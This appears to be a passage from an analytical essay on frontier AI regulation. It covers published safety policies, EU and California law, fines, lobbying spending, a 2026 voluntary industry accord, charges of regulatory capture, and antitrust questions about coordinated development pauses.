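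Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that tests AI models. The 12 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A separate METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories with no policy: Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. Nvidia was the only other company without a policy in the March 2025 version of the list, so at most one more company followed the others' example over the next nine months.

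The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter test and said in February 2025 that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Its press release appears in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

A developer can publish a safety policy that promises little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 such policies with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 policies gave internal auditors no role. The scores cover only what the companies had written, so a developer's practice could be better or worse.

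They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 had promised on each criterion. A regulator could compare each company against this figure. Having more developers helps, since each one may be the first to promise something useful. But a strong race to the top should have narrowed the gap between 18% and 54% without a regulator, and that had not happened by the end of 2025.

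### From promises to law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, secure them and report serious incidents. A developer can show that it complies by signing the EU's code of practice, which obliges it to give the EU AI Office a safety policy that meets set criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show in another way that it complies.

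The companies at the frontier signed in full, while two that were behind them did not. Mistral doesn't fit this pattern, because it was well behind the frontier and signed anyway. It had not published a safety policy by December 2025, but it may still have given one to the AI Office, which is a separate duty that the public can't check. Mistral also came last in the July 2026 safety index, a result that the Future of Life Institute contrasts with Europe's leading role in AI regulation. The index covers much more than the Act requires, so a low grade is not evidence that Mistral broke the law.

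California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on what developers choose to promise. A large developer must publish a safety policy, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation of that policy. Stelling and colleagues note that, when they wrote, it was legally unclear what counted as a violation.

A law that enforces only a company's own promises rewards vague ones, and will sometimes lead the company to promise less. A promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to finish a list of tests before every release. Close competition makes vague promises more attractive, because a precise one could force a developer to delay a release at a bad moment. Anthropic softened its promise to pause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It gave other reasons, and a gap of one month is little evidence that the law caused the change.

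The size of the fine matters too. Suppose skipping a test lets a developer release a model a week earlier and earn an extra $20 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the fine were guaranteed. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose them. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, so even a one-in-twenty chance of paying it would cost $30 million on average, more than the developer would gain by skipping the test. Bad publicity could also deter a developer, perhaps more than the Californian fine.

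A company can also avoid a law by moving its operations abroad or leaving the market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue in *AI regulation* that moving is cheaper for digital services than for physical goods. Google, for example, scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and Europeans could still use the result. Countries may encourage such moves. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light rules, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched some of its incentives. Governments can respond by applying their rules to any company that sells to their citizens, wherever it does the work.

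A developer that sells in a regulated market has to comply with its rules or stop selling there, and rivals make it more expensive to stop. Suppose European customers bring a developer $400 million a year in profit, and complying with a European rule would cost $100 million. The developer withholds its newest model to put pressure on the regulator. Without a good rival, perhaps a tenth of its customers leave, costing it $40 million, which is less than the cost of complying. With a rival that complies, half of them might leave, costing it $200 million, so complying would be less expensive. This is one of the clearer ways competition could improve compliance, but it fails if all the leading developers withhold their models together, because customers then have nobody to switch to.

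### Who finds the breaches

Rivals could also help enforce rules by reporting one another. They know what a proper test involves, and people they hire from a competitor may tell them what happened there. Similarly, companies often complain about each other to competition authorities.

However, academics and non-profit groups, not rival developers, produced the assessments of the White House and Seoul promises. One reason may be that accusing a rival invites the same questions about the accuser. If a regulator then inspected both companies, an accuser with problems of its own could lose more than it gained. The leading developers also recruit from one another and increasingly lobby together, so a public accusation could damage a useful relationship.

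Developers can also exploit a rival's breach without reporting it, by using a competitor clause to relax their own safeguards. A regulator could make this harder by requiring developers to report their evidence about the rival before using such a clause.

### Money for lobbying and elections

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on lobbying the US federal government in the first half of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Anthropic spent $3.53 million, about three times its spending a year earlier. The figures come from the Financial Times, as reported by the Korean journalist 정. In the newspaper's analysis, both companies wanted to prevent excessive regulation and to influence the rules that Congress did pass.

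The increase happened while the two companies were close competitors, but the stakes had also risen. Both developers were growing quickly, and Congress was considering laws written specifically for them. Data on two companies over one year are not enough to separate the effect of competition from that of higher stakes, so the increase does not necessarily contradict the finding by Cowgill and colleagues that mergers raise lobbying.

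The sums given for elections are larger than those spent on lobbying. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. That is almost six times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the month before and the months after. An opposing group, Leading the Future, wants a single light national framework instead of separate state laws. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

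Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. In November 2026 he also co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on superintelligence, so an executive's donations don't reliably predict what a company will later ask for. The politicians that executives and companies hope to influence are also changing. Parekh notes that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027.

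### Where developers split and where they agree

The split between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one side and Meta and Nvidia on the other follows their business interests fairly closely. Meta wants other companies to build on models it gives away, and rules that require checks before release could hinder this. Nvidia sells more chips when AI development speeds up, and Meta is one of its main customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly sell access to closed models. According to 정, the three discussed an industry-funded supervisor modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trailed theirs, supported a slower pace but was wary of letting the largest developers run such a body.

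OpenAI and Anthropic also share an interest in restricting Chinese open-weight models, which cost less to use. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, says in the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the timing of their calls for a slower pace is "very suspicious". She thinks they are sincerely worried about safety and also about their sales. The companies' warnings may be correct even if they profit from them, because users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model.

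*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. Each company promised four layers of control: technical safeguards and monitoring, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

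The companies could agree to the accord because it leaves the difficult choices to each of them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a developer could keep its promise with either a demanding auditor or a lenient one. The text starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which also quotes Mark Zuckerberg welcoming the accord. That belief is much closer to Meta's position than to Anthropic's.

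The accord may still lead to further measures. It says that turning its steps into law "may make sense" later, and the companies are due to meet regularly to agree on standards. Because all six companies signed, it is also awkward for any of them to argue that outside audits are impossible. But a law that needed every developer's consent would probably require no more than the most reluctant one would accept.

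### The charge of regulatory capture

Two months later, Amodei proposed going much further. His essay of 30 November lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside each company, a "speed limit" on using AI to build its successor, and control over the pace of frontier development. According to the Axios article that Ya Libnan reposted, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block a training run or a release.

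David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture. He described audits and evaluators as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, made a similar charge, as have critics of big business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning it and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

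Fixed costs are a problem for small developers. The American Conservative says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. If that figure is right, a developer with annual revenue of $5 billion would spend 4% of it on such a contract, and one with $500 million would spend 40%.

Whether small developers would have to pay depends on whom the law covers. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes how the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, divides developers by size. Large developers would have to publish a safety policy and pay for an annual audit of whether they follow it. Only very large ones would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether the policy is good enough. A company counts as very large if it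 has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

OpenAI's lobbyists supported provisions of this bill even though the heaviest duties would fall on companies of OpenAI's size, which counts against the simplest version of Sacks's charge. Part of the problem remains, because the licensed assessors could become a bottleneck. If there were only three, the largest developers could keep them busy all year, and a challenger that had just crossed the threshold might wait months for its first assessment. The bill's sponsors anticipated this risk and would have a government watchdog report on the supply of assessors every year. The bill would also override some state laws, so a developer that expects the states to be stricter has another reason to support it.

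The main reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that a rule binding every developer removes the competitive penalty for being careful. Amodei's speed limit illustrates this. Suppose a leader finishes its new model seven weeks before its rival finishes an equivalent one. If both must wait 60 days before using their models to build the next ones, the leader still starts seven weeks earlier, as it would without the rule. If only the leader waits, the rival starts 11 days before the leader.

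Parekh reports that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of the limit voluntarily, which in the example would use up two weeks of its seven-week lead. Anthropic is willing to wait 14 days alone but asks for 60 to 90 days if everyone has to wait. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition limits the caution of a developer that says it wants to be careful. It could exaggerate the effect, because Anthropic gives up nothing by asking for a long wait as long as Congress seems unlikely to impose one.

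The charge of regulatory capture fits OpenAI's proposed cap on how far AI may surpass human intelligence less well than it fits audits. Suppose the cap were 180 on Epoch AI's index, with Anthropic and OpenAI at 174 and Google at 166. The two leaders would reach the cap first and have to stop, while Google could catch up. The cap would protect the leaders only if they were also the first to get permission to exceed it, which would depend on who judged the safeguards.

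Open-weight developers have the strongest grounds for complaint. A company that sells access to a closed model can add safeguards or switch the model off after release, but it can't do either to a model people have already downloaded. A government would therefore have to be more certain that an open model is safe before allowing its release. Exempting open models would protect competition, but the rules would then not cover models whose safeguards anyone can remove. This conflict would exist even if Anthropic and OpenAI had no commercial interest in the outcome.

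Demands from outsiders also test developers' responsiveness. In September, members of Congress asked for measures that Amodei had not offered. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wanted a ban on self-improving AI, and criminal penalties and civil liability for illegal acts by AI systems. Senator Chris Van Hollen said OpenAI should withdraw GPT-6 Astra unless it could guarantee the model's safety. OpenAI released a successor to that model in November.

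Liability is not among Amodei's five principles either. Unlike the price of an audit, liability grows with the harm a company causes, so it would generally cost a large developer more than a small one. If the leading developers supported strict liability for themselves, it would be much harder to accuse them of regulatory capture. Their current proposals may well be good for the public, but their agreement to rules they wrote is weak evidence that they respond to other people's demands.

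AI companies' lobbying has not yet produced the stricter rules they say they want. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios counted no new laws. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" for his second, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all called for limits or regulation at about the same time.

### Permission to cooperate

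Until Congress acts, developers could try to agree among themselves to slow down. Antitrust law makes that risky, which is why Amodei asked for permission. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter useful cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators which kinds of safety coordination the law allowed. That year, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines, in which they had accepted that competitors sometimes need to work together.

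*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel". The experiments on collusion give this worry some support.

The strength of the objection depends on what the developers want to do together. Felstead lists among the possibilities testing one another's models, which OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025, and telling one another about incidents. Neither requires a company to sell less or charge more. A joint pause restricts output, and planning one could require rivals to reveal when they expect to release their next models. They could use the same information to avoid competing on price around those releases.

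An antitrust exemption for joint tests and incident reports would therefore be a modest change, while one for joint pauses would let a few companies decide how much competition their customers get. A law that set the pace of development would make an exemption for pauses mostly unnecessary, because developers would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with one another. Amodei prefers such a law because, he argues, only a legal mandate can bind every company. If Congress granted the exemption without the law, the companies could coordinate, but nobody outside them could make them do so for safety.

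Congress could make an exemption for joint pauses harder to abuse by requiring an official to attend the meetings, forbidding discussion of prices or customers, making the companies publish their agreements, and letting the exemption expire after a year or two. Developers that wanted only to make a pause possible would lose little by accepting these conditions.
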